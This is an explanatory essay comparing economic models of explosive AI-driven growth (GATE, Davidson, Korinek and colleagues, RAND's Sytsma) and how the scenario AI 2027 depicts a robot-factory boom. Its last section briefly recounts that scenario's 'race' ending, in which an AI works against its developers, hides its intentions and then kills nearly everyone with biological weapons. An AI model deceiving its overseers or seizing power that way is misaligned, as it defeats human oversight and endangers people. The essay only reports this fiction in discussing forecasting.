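# Stories about explosive economic growth from AI: how they are written, why they strain belief and whether they match their models

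## What explosive growth means

Explosive growth is growth of the world economy at 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. At that rate the economy doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty today. Some economic models produce growth this fast once AI systems and robots can do nearly all the work that people do now. A few writers have tried to describe what living in such an economy would be like, often with robot factories that build more robot factories. This is hard partly because readers are used to how much changes in a year at 3 percent growth, while ten years at 30 percent would make the economy about fourteen times larger.

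The quantity that doubles is gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces for final use in a year. Counting only final use keeps the flour in a loaf from being counted twice, once at the mill and again at the bakery. Gross world product is the worldwide version of gross domestic product, or GDP. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, also describes it as world population multiplied by average income. The two methods agree because the money one person spends becomes somebody else's income. World population changes little in ten years, so in an explosive decade almost all the growth would have to appear as higher average income, however unevenly people shared it. Output can double even if firms make the same number of things, as long as each is worth twice as much, though how well GDP captures that is a separate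 problem.

### Compounding

The growth rate, g, is the proportion by which output rises from one year to the next, so 30 percent is 0.30. After t years at a constant rate, output stands at (1 + g)^t times its starting level. Setting that expression equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
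|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top row roughly matches the present. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

People who discuss AI and growth often treat "20 to 30 percent" a year as a single figure, and over a year or two it nearly is. After ten years, though, an economy growing at 30 percent would be more than twice the size of one growing at 20 percent, and after twenty years about five times the size (190 times the starting level, compared with 38). The common method of estimating doubling time, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, also becomes inaccurate when growth is this fast. It works well at 3 percent, but at 100 percent it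 gives 0.7 years instead of one.

### Where the 30 percent line comes from

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already used the phrase "transformative AI" for AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30 percent a year, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave any strong reason to dismiss the idea. The 30 percent threshold is a round number, ten times the usual 3 percent, and nothing in particular changes when growth crosses it.

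Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy illustrates explosive growth by speeding up past changes tenfold. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950; at ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk for a ten-hour charge. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, the change from that first phone to widespread smartphones would have taken four years.

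These pictures are useful, but they slightly exaggerate. Because growth compounds, one year at 30 percent equals just under nine years at 3 percent, and ten years at 30 percent multiply output by 14, while a century at 3 percent multiplies it by 19. For anyone writing a story, it matters more that the growth rate is a total, which doesn't determine what happens in any one industry. Davidson also notes that fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does now, so long as other things grow fast enough to make up for it. An economy growing at 30 percent a year might electrify in seven years, but it could also grow in many other ways.

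Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter definition, counting a year as explosive only if gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If an economy produces 100, falls to 60 in a war and recovers to 90 the year after, it has grown by 50 percent in that last year. That meets a simple threshold of 30 percent a year, but under Erdil and Besiroglu's rule the economy would have to exceed 130. The two definitions are equivalent for an economy that never shrinks, but they can differ in stories where a catastrophe precedes the boom. The stricter one is clearly better there, since rebuilding what people already knew how to build is different from growing well beyond any earlier level of output.

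How likely is any of this? Davidson put at least 10 percent on AI-driven explosive growth this century. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth were about even. The economic forecasters in a survey that Davidson reviewed were far more conservative: every one of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. (The survey gave them no prompt about advanced AI, so it's hard to know how many had considered it.)

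### Jumps, steady growth and acceleration

Very different histories can include a year of 30 percent growth, so a story can describe that year correctly and still be wrong about the rest of the history.

Output might jump once and then go back to growing as before, which economists call a level effect. The jump can be small. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts, including one with a total gain of 7 percent spread over ten years, after which growth returns to its old trend of about 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu get a far larger jump in a simple case where machines do nine tenths of all tasks almost without limit, while the remaining tenth still ties up scarce resources and holds back the rest. With a middling assumption about how badly it holds them back, output ends up a hundred times higher. Whether anyone would call that explosive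 depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise averages 30 percent a year or more if it happens within about seventeen years, but less than 10 percent if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as a weaker argument than their others, partly because it depends heavily on machines doing their tasks "almost without limit". If automation only ever gave each task ten times the input, output could rise at most tenfold, and would have to do so in less than nine years to average 30 percent a year.

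The table shows steady fast growth, with the same percentage every year for as long as it lasts. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) tie this growth to a single number, how many machines one machine can build in a year. If machines need no human help and that number stays at one, one machine becomes two, then four, then eight, and the growth rate stays constant.

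The growth rate itself can keep rising if machines keep getting better at building machines. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. If it then quadruples in the third, one robot has become 24, compared with eight if the number had doubled every year. Acceleration is easy to miss at first. An economy that grows by 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent in successive years ends up 3.5 times its original size, slightly smaller than one that grew at a steady 30 percent. If its growth rate doubles once more, then a year later it is nearly twice as large as the steady one.

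An earlier version of the same survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020), distinguishes two degrees of acceleration. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity by a particular date. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. Trammell and Korinek say that this is physically impossible, and that steady exponential growth can't go on forever either. A real economy could still follow one of these curves for a while, until it ran short of something like land or energy. A writer therefore needs some idea of where on the curve the story is set and what eventually slows growth.

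Davidson uses "explosive" to describe a speed, while growth theorists often use "explosion" for the shape of the path, and neither implies the other. Steady growth at 30 percent a year is explosive in Davidson's sense but does not accelerate. Conversely, the Stanford economist Charles Jones sums up a set of simulations by writing, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" The simulated paths in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, run as far as 2160, and the chart's growth-rate axis stops at 25 percent. Published scenarios also combine acceleration with steady growth. In one that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes, growth climbs from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year and stays there from 2045, still well short of Davidson's threshold. The same paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the possibility of 30 percent a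 year or even "multiple doublings a year". Two doublings a year is growth of 300 percent, so one story cannot illustrate both ends of that range.

### Why AI could matter

Davidson explains the case for AI with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the people who would gain most from them would raise world output. A second billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because laptops need people to use them and factories can't make people. Greater wealth doesn't automatically produce more workers either. Since about 1880, people in the richer countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose. Software that could do whatever a person does with a laptop would remove that limit, and capable robots would remove it for physical work. Firms could then turn part of their output into more workers, who would produce more output,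 part of which could again become workers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI systems are also far easier to copy than people, so the cost of training one is spread over every copy. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), full automation could push growth up towards the pace at which the world accumulates computing power, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. The argument depends heavily on automation being full. Davidson means AI that can replace people in most jobs, including frontier research and running factories, and he takes seriously the objection that a few tasks only humans can do might hold back everything else.

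### Scenario narratives and model runs

A scenario narrative is a concrete story, with specific dates, about how things might go, written as a forecast or to help people think about the future. The best-known recent example in AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that it was a "scenario forecast" describing the future its writers thought most likely out of many possible ones, and that it was sure to be wrong in various ways.

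Climate researchers have written scenarios for much longer and claim less for them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), describes scenarios as plausible descriptions of possible futures "without ascribed likelihoods". The IPCC says a scenario consists of a "storyline", which is an internally consistent prose account of how the world develops, and the numerical projections based on it.

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11 percent. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, acknowledges in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true. But he says working things through in detail gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even when any one of them is unlikely.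 For example, the timeline in AI 2027 roughly matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began. By publication his median had moved later, though the team still saw the story's date as at or near the single most likely year.

A model run, by contrast, produces a series of numbers for each variable. An economist writes down a growth model, a set of equations that turns assumptions about labour, capital, technology and AI into a path of output over time, then chooses values for the unknowns and computes the result. Jones presents one such exercise as three charts, showing the growth rate, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and income per person. Each chart has one line for full automation, one for incomplete automation and one for a baseline in between. The charts don't include events, such as the building of a factory or the loss of an election, or show what people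 buy with their income.

Unlike a model run, a story has no equations forcing its numbers to fit together. An author can write that the economy grows 30 percent a year from 2030 and then describe a 2040 with the same houses, the same roads and about twice as many machines. At that rate, the economy would produce about fourteen times as much in 2040 as in 2030, so a consistent story would have to show far more new output than this.

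## What the growth models assume and produce

In growth models, AI produces fast growth through a loop. Spending on computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, and more of each kind. This work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Modellers disagree about how strong each step is, by enough to account for the difference between growth of 6 percent a year and growth of 23 percent.

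The most detailed public version of the loop is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). The research group Epoch AI released it in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the settings and see the results. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the loop into three modules.

### From computing power to output

The AI development module turns spending into "effective compute", which is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or better algorithms. The better the chips and algorithms are, the smaller the percentage improvement that a given research budget buys. A better chip design helps only with chips bought afterwards, while a better algorithm immediately makes every existing chip more useful. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub thought this distinction important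 for predicting investment and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

In GATE's automation module, effective compute is used to train larger AI systems, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and to run them, which supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. Past a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute used to run AI on it divided by the compute needed to match one human worker.

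The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with everything else that production needs:

Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is total output, T is the work done by people and AI together, and K is capital such as buildings and machines. F is things nobody can make more of, such as land. A is general productivity, or whatever else technology contributes, and GATE holds it constant. The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. If α, the exponent on capital, is 0.3, then 10 percent more capital raises output by about 3 percent.

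An imaginary planner then divides the output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner knows how automation will go and chooses the split that gives a typical household the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The investment gives the next year's economy more chips, better algorithms and more machines, and the process repeats.

Expanding quickly costs extra in GATE, and the total extra cost rises with the square of the speed. If the setting that controls this is one year, enlarging the stock of machines and buildings by 10 percent in a year costs 5 percent more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs 50 percent more. But capital becomes productive as soon as the planner pays for it, so the model has no construction delays, which a story can hardly leave out.

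### How one slow task limits the total

Bottlenecks enter through T. With two equally important tasks, and with x and y standing for the amount of work done on each, the formula is

T = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

GATE applies the same principle to a continuous range of tasks instead of two. The substitution parameter is ρ (rho). If ρ were 1, T would be the average of x and y, and plenty of one task could make up for a shortage of the other. In GATE, ρ must be negative (the default is −0.65), which makes the tasks complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The further ρ falls below zero, the worse the bottleneck.

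Suppose a firm designs and installs kitchens, with one unit of each kind of work, so T is 1. AI then takes over the design, while people continue to do the installation. Ten times as much design raises T to 2.1, a hundred times as much to 2.7, and a thousand times as much to just under 2.9. Even unlimited design would raise T only to 2.9, because people still have to install the kitchens.

The designers could learn to install kitchens, which would double the number of installers and raise the limit to 5.8. In GATE's default setting, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately and at no cost. In the alternative setting, they never work again. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the difference between the settings matters more as automation proceeds. The table applies the formula with ρ = −0.65, starting from T = 1, under the assumption that AI can do its share of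 the tasks in unlimited quantity.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit on T if displaced workers stop working | Limit on T if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 350 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 120,000 |

If AI does 100 percent of tasks, there are no remaining tasks to limit the gain. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a story in which AI does "almost everything" could describe very different economies depending on how many tasks are left.

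The table also shows why fast growth in the middle of the process can't last unless AI keeps learning new tasks. If AI can do 30 percent of tasks and workers move freely, T can rise to about two and a half times its starting level, which takes five years at 20 percent a year. A story in which AI stops at 30 percent of tasks should therefore also have growth fade.

Using a single ρ for the whole economy is a strong simplification. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who discussed GATE in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), pointed out that it requires the same degree of substitution between every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Benzell had commented on the model during its development and thought Epoch AI had only partly addressed his comments. Fradkin gave the example of the podcast's transcript, which software now produces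 almost unaided. Without that software they would probably have gone without a transcript, so automating the task added little. Fradkin conceded that macroeconomists make this kind of simplification all the time.

Golub objected more to ρ staying constant over time. AI that handles routine work might at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. GATE also has a fixed list of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work as the old ones disappear. Golub suspected that these assumptions might make the model's broad predictions fragile, as well as its numbers, but the review was enthusiastic overall and recommended publication.

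### GATE's default run

With its default settings, GATE produces world growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of its developers, call such early growth "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux* and consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell added that the easiest way to get there would be for the economy to rebound after much of it was destroyed in 2026, but Erdil and Besiroglu's stricter definition rules out that kind of rebound. World growth in 2026 is still close to 3 percent, with no sign of the acceleration that the default run requires.

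Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation fast growth required. In the default run, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. AI doesn't necessarily do all the tasks it can do.

The investment figures are stranger than the growth figures. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner's best choice for 2025 would have been to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI had given a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year when it announced *GATE* (2025) three months earlier. The reasoning is that workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year and full automation would transfer much of their work to AI, so achieving it even a little sooner is worth an enormous amount. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced in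 2025, was a commitment of $500 billion, a fiftieth of the $25 trillion.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why no one invested $25 trillion: firms capture only part of the benefit, investors are uncertain and expect regulation or taxes, and the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it seems at least as good as evidence against the default run. In that run, the planner starts an investment boom in 2025 that leads to the growth in 2027. No boom on that scale started, so the 2027 figure was already doubtful two years in advance. A story that uses GATE's early growth also has to include the boom, with a large part of the world's investment moving out of ordinary capital and into chip factories and data centres before AI has produced much in return.

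Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model's projections more conservative. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a firm would if competitors could copy its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever get beyond a certain share of tasks. The third keeps displaced workers from ever finding other work. With all three switched on, Potlogea and Ho still get 12 percent growth when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth near full automation. Undervaluing research barely changes the initial investment. Adding uncertainty lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above anything seen in reality.

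Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that fast growth is a robust result. Benzell and Fradkin drew almost the opposite conclusion from trying the website. The most pessimistic settings it allowed still gave them 10 percent growth in 2030, and Benzell thought a planning tool should allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off. If the settings exclude that future, getting fast growth under all of them is weaker evidence that the result is robust. Benzell and Fradkin also found that changing one poorly known setting, the range of compute over which automation happens, moved the growth surge from 2027 to 2028.

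According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts, and the general pattern is more trustworthy than the quantities. A writer can therefore rely more on the model's order of events (investment, then wider automation, then faster growth) than on its dates or percentages.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model shares much of its approach with GATE, including the idea that AI needs a certain amount of additional compute to get from doing some tasks to doing all of them. Davidson mainly asked how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20 percent of cognitive work, measured by economic value, to doing 100 percent. He thought it about as likely as not that this would take less than three years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it did better than earlier models at showing how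 automation earns money that pays for more chip factories. The disadvantage is that GATE sets spending at whatever an all-knowing planner would choose. In Davidson's model the user sets how quickly AI investment ramps up, so a writer can at least see that assumption and ask whether it looks reasonable.

### What happens after full automation

In Davidson's laptop example, the limit is that there are too few people to use the machines. That limit disappears in GATE once AI can do every task, because investment then adds labour as well as capital, and doubling both roughly doubles output. Growth depends on how much the economy reinvests and how much each unit of investment yields. Suppose that every $100 of chips and machines produces $50 of output a year, that the economy reinvests 60 percent of its output, and that 5 percent of the equipment wears out each year. The stock grows by $25, or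 25 percent, in the first year and by another 25 percent in the next.

So growth levels off at a high rate. The *GATE* paper describes this plateau as a common prediction of models in which growth comes only from accumulating inputs, and leaves for future work a test of whether it would persist if research were modelled more realistically. AI in GATE can improve chips and AI algorithms, but it can't discover a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel, because general productivity never changes. Letting AI improve productivity would, under many settings, make growth accelerate towards infinite output, which GATE's method for comparing streams of consumption can't easily handle. A realistic version would also need limits on factors such as energy, heat and raw materials. The plateau after full automation comes partly from leaving out both the things that would speed growth up and many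 of the things that would slow it down.

Benzell found GATE most believable in the middle of the automation curve and thought the really odd behaviour began near the top. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the program can fail to find the planner's best choice under some settings, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result disappears. GATE is therefore least useful for stories about the decades after full automation.

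### Fifteen percent growth without robots

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model of the United States that runs only to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, present three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. Growth in 2030 is 2.4 percent a year in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one, compared with 2 percent without AI. (They measure growth in logarithms, and in ordinary terms the last figure is nearer 17 percent.)

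None of this requires better robots, because AI in the model affects only cognitive workers, a group that includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff and makes up 62 percent of employment. In the extreme scenario, AI by 2030 can do half of all the work people do, measured by what employers pay for it, and employers use it for 60 percent of that half. AI therefore does 30 percent of the economy's labour tasks, which is almost half of all cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, and in nine cases out of ten it replaces the worker instead of helping.

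The growth calculation starts with labour's share of costs, which is 60 percent. Multiplying 0.6 by the 30 percent of tasks that AI does, and by a productivity gain of 0.8 in logarithms, gives 0.144, or about 14 percent. The exact solution is 13 percent. Firms also respond by adding capital, which ends up 56 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Together, these changes make GDP 32 percent higher. Growth in the final year is so fast because most of the rise comes after 2027.

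The 15 percent growth rate at the start of 2030 is mostly a level effect, like the one-off jumps described earlier, but still in progress. Employers can adopt AI for each task only once, and they eventually run out of cognitive tasks. Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030 largely because they deliberately left robotics out of the model, so extending the curve into the 2030s would mean adding that assumption. The 15 percent rate is also for the United States alone, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent, the world would grow at about 6 percent.

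The model is unusually useful for its projections of how workers fare. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher because physical and personal work becomes relatively scarce. Nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Total income from work is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

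Some of these results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody can measure well in advance. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about this. When capital is slow to respond, the average wage is 9 percent below the path without AI, and GDP is 21 percent above it. When investors will supply any amount at the usual return, the average wage is 30 percent higher and GDP 43 percent higher. Two writers could therefore assume equally capable AI and reasonably disagree about whether most people get poorer.

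The outcome also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages fall freely, they end up 42 percent below the path without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6 percent. If wages hardly fall, unemployment among these workers reaches 24 percent. A story could show many office workers unemployed or many working for much lower pay, and either would fit the model.

### Agent World and Tool World

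*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, looks much further ahead. It compares two scenarios for an advanced economy, calibrated to the United States, from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people. In "Agent World", it can replace them completely, both in ordinary work and in research. The model adds agents to the number of workers, counting each as between one and ten people, so no human-only tasks hold up the rest.

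Sytsma ran both worlds 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The Agent World figure seems surprisingly low. It is well under half of what Korinek and colleagues get for 2030 with AI doing 30 percent of the tasks, even though Agent World allows AI to replace every worker.

One reason is that agents may be scarce even when they are allowed to replace people. Their number depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Sytsma's range for agents per unit is 0.00001 to 0.01, a thousandfold difference. Some Agent Worlds have less than a tenth as many agents as people, while others have thousands of times more. In about 2 percent of runs, agents are so few and so inefficient that Tool World grows slightly faster than Agent World.

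Averages can also hide a late acceleration. An economy that grows at 2 percent for fifteen years and then at 25 percent for five averages only 7.3 percent. Sytsma finds a similar late acceleration when agents make up more than 90 percent of the research workforce. By 2045 those economies are growing faster than Tool World by at least 25 percentage points according to the summary, or more than 15 according to the introduction. So Agent World includes explosive growth, but mostly in a minority of runs and towards the end.

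A few very fast runs also pull up the averages, so the mean difference in growth is 3.8 points while the median is 2.6. On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045, but an economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 percent would be only about 1.7 times as large. The smaller number is the better guide for a story about a typical Agent World. That world is much less dramatic, with incomes growing about as fast as in a successful developing country.

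Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and does what people want, and that the change causes no political backlash or social disruption. The figures are meant to show the possible economic gain if those assumptions hold. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but it leaves out most of what a novelist would want to write about.

### Why the results differ so much

The bottleneck setting explains less of the spread than one might expect. Korinek and colleagues use a value equivalent to a ρ of −1, somewhat stricter than GATE's −0.65, which lowers the limit in the kitchen example from 2.9 to 2. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE usually still accelerates greatly with values much stricter than the default.

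How much AI adds to each task it can do seems to matter more than the share of tasks it can do. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI does 30 percent of tasks when growth reaches 15 percent, and GATE can produce more than 20 percent growth at the same share. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, automating a task cuts its cost by a little more than half. In GATE, however, as many digital workers can do an automated task as the available computers can run, and the planner pays for a great many computers. The shares also aren't quite comparable, since one measures what employers use AI for and the other measures what AI could do.

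The models' assumptions about investment differ just as widely. GATE's planner puts about a quarter of world output into AI at the beginning. Sytsma allows between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP for computing hardware, and finds that this share and the number of agents per unit of hardware most affect how far Agent World pulls ahead. Korinek and colleagues don't separate computers from other capital.

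In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, additional research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, partly because research budgets grow only in line with GDP and partly because discoveries take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. In Sytsma's Agent World, agents can become researchers in huge numbers, and the fastest runs depend on this. GATE includes research only on chips and AI. A story that combines the boom with a scientific revolution therefore has support in Agent World's fastest runs but very little in the other two models.

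Physical work may be the most important difference for stories about robot factories. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE assumes that AI without a body can perfectly replace people in every task, including manual ones, when in practice it would need equipment such as robots. Sytsma counts robot hardware as part of an AI agent and doesn't model its production separately. Korinek and colleagues leave robotics out. These models can produce the growth rate required for a story about self-expanding industry, but they don't describe that industry. Estimates based on what each industry buys from the others come closer.

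### What a storyteller can take from each model

The models supply some parts of a story in great detail and others not at all.

| Model | What a writer can use | What the writer must invent or find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | World output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks AI can do, over time | Wages, prices, interest rates, robots, differences between countries |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Time from partial to full automation of cognitive work, with the growth in compute behind it | Pay, ownership, the physical side of production |
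| Korinek and colleagues | US growth, pay and unemployment for two groups of workers, returns to capital, all to 2030 | Everything after 2030, robots, financial crises, politics |
| Sytsma | A range of growth paths to 2045 and the number of AI agents in each | Displaced workers, who receives the income, accidents, energy shortages |

GATE has no employers and therefore no wages. A planner assigns work directly, and one representative household consumes whatever isn't invested. *GATE* lists this as a limitation, partly because real market prices would give people an early way to check the model. Without wages, the model can't show whether anyone is poor, and it can neither confirm nor contradict a story whose characters take a pay cut during the boom.

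Output is equally abstract. GATE treats it as a single good, Y, which can be consumed or invested in chips, research and buildings. When Y doubles, the model splits the increase between consumption and investment, but it doesn't divide consumption into housing, medicine or computer games. Korinek and colleagues divide work into many tasks, but those tasks also combine into a single final good. None of these models includes rent, or the price of a haircut or a tonne of copper.

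The models also contain no places, firms or laws. GATE includes chip factories, but not their owners or a local council that could refuse permission to build one. Korinek and colleagues come closest to describing recognisable lives. From their extreme scenario, a writer could take an electrician in 2030 who earns a third more than she otherwise would have, and her brother, an accountant who has been looking for work for months. The writer would have to invent their town, her employer, their rent and whether the government has done anything for him.

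## How existing stories portray such economies

No one seems to have published a story that narrates a run of *GATE* or of Davidson's takeoff model. GATE's developers wanted users to explore a wide range of scenarios, but these scenarios are groups of settings and the curves they produce. Writers of stories about very fast growth have usually started from something else, such as a forecast of AI research or the falling price of robots, and worked out the economy afterwards. One story from 2026 is based on an economic model, but its writers built that model themselves.

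### A boom with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over its research. In late 2027 some of its staff find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending OpenBrain keeps using the system, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee of humans keeps control. The economy booms in both endings. Korinek and colleagues treat the story as a benchmark for their own extreme scenario, alongside GATE and Davidson's model.

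In the race ending, an arms race sets off the boom. The American and Chinese governments each hear from their own AI that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both set up special economic zones where the usual regulations don't apply and an AI plans all production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere come to the zones for very high pay, and the AI tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build factories far beyond anything people could design. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it makes more factories and machines.

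By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. In the story it doubles faster, because the zones can buy from the ordinary economy or strip it for parts.

A year later the zones are so crowded with robots that governments open new ones around the world. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and the Dow Jones index of American shares has just passed one million, about 25 times its level when the story came out. Most people live on a luxurious basic income or keep doing their old jobs as a formality. A few still trade with the robots' economy, for example by finding disused equipment and selling it for scrap. By early 2030 the factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and start to spread into places where people live. The AI releases its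 biological weapons a few months later.

The slowdown ending gives a better explanation of how the robot factories get started. American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts converting them and can pay with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It projects a million robots a month by mid-2028, about six months before production reaches that level in the race ending, so the slowdown applies to AI research but not to industry.

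The robots include self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that many of the machines can't move about and are new kinds of machine tool, such as printers that make tiny metal parts. American factories already make a million cars a month, so the same number of robots is large for a new industry but imaginable, and most of the drama comes from the doubling that follows.

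By 2029 in the slowdown ending, there is fusion power, cities are clean and safe, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. But inequality grows enormously. Billionaires become trillionaires, and things nobody can make more of, such as Manhattan penthouses, become even less affordable for ordinary people. The government is on course to get almost all its revenue from AI companies, much as a poor country might live off giant oil fields. These are some of the story's most useful economic details, because they show what stays scarce when nearly everything else is cheap.

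The passage about the boom itself is almost word for word the same in both endings. People lose their jobs but are happy about it, GDP growth is "stratospheric", tax revenue rises just as fast, and new medicines arrive every week. The AI has a different name, and the drug regulator is painfully slow in one version and has AI officials in the other. Yet humanity has two years left in the race ending and is about to settle the solar system in the other. Some of the likeness makes sense, because the AI in the race ending is hiding its intentions and wants everything to look fine. But it also suggests that the boom is mostly background, as the only named person who benefits from it is the investor Peter Thiel, who gets a flying car.

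### Where the doubling time comes from

Neither ending gives a growth rate for the economy as a whole. The doubling time of about a year applies only to the zones, and Kokotajlo and colleagues defend it in a sidebar through a series of comparisons. They cite Davidson's 2021 report and Epoch AI's review of the arguments about explosive growth, but don't take a number from either.

The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, and China's has at times doubled in less than ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself in that time. Many plants and insects double in weeks, and very advanced robots might eventually double as fast. Bacteria double in hours. The sidebar's most extreme example is an artificial alga that would double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months, while other machines fed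 on it and turned it into useful products.

Only the car factory comes with any arithmetic. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant's weight isn't public, so Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has a bit more than half as much floor space. Scaling up gives about 590,000 tons, though the real figure is probably lower because a skyscraper needs heavier supports. At 590,000 tons, the plant would produce its own weight in cars in about five months.

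The comparison leaves out too much to show that a year is cautious. The factory buys its steel, batteries and chips from other factories, and making its own weight in cars doesn't produce a second factory. The biological examples are even weaker evidence, since they show that matter can copy itself quickly but not that an industry could. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge these limits, likening the exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars.

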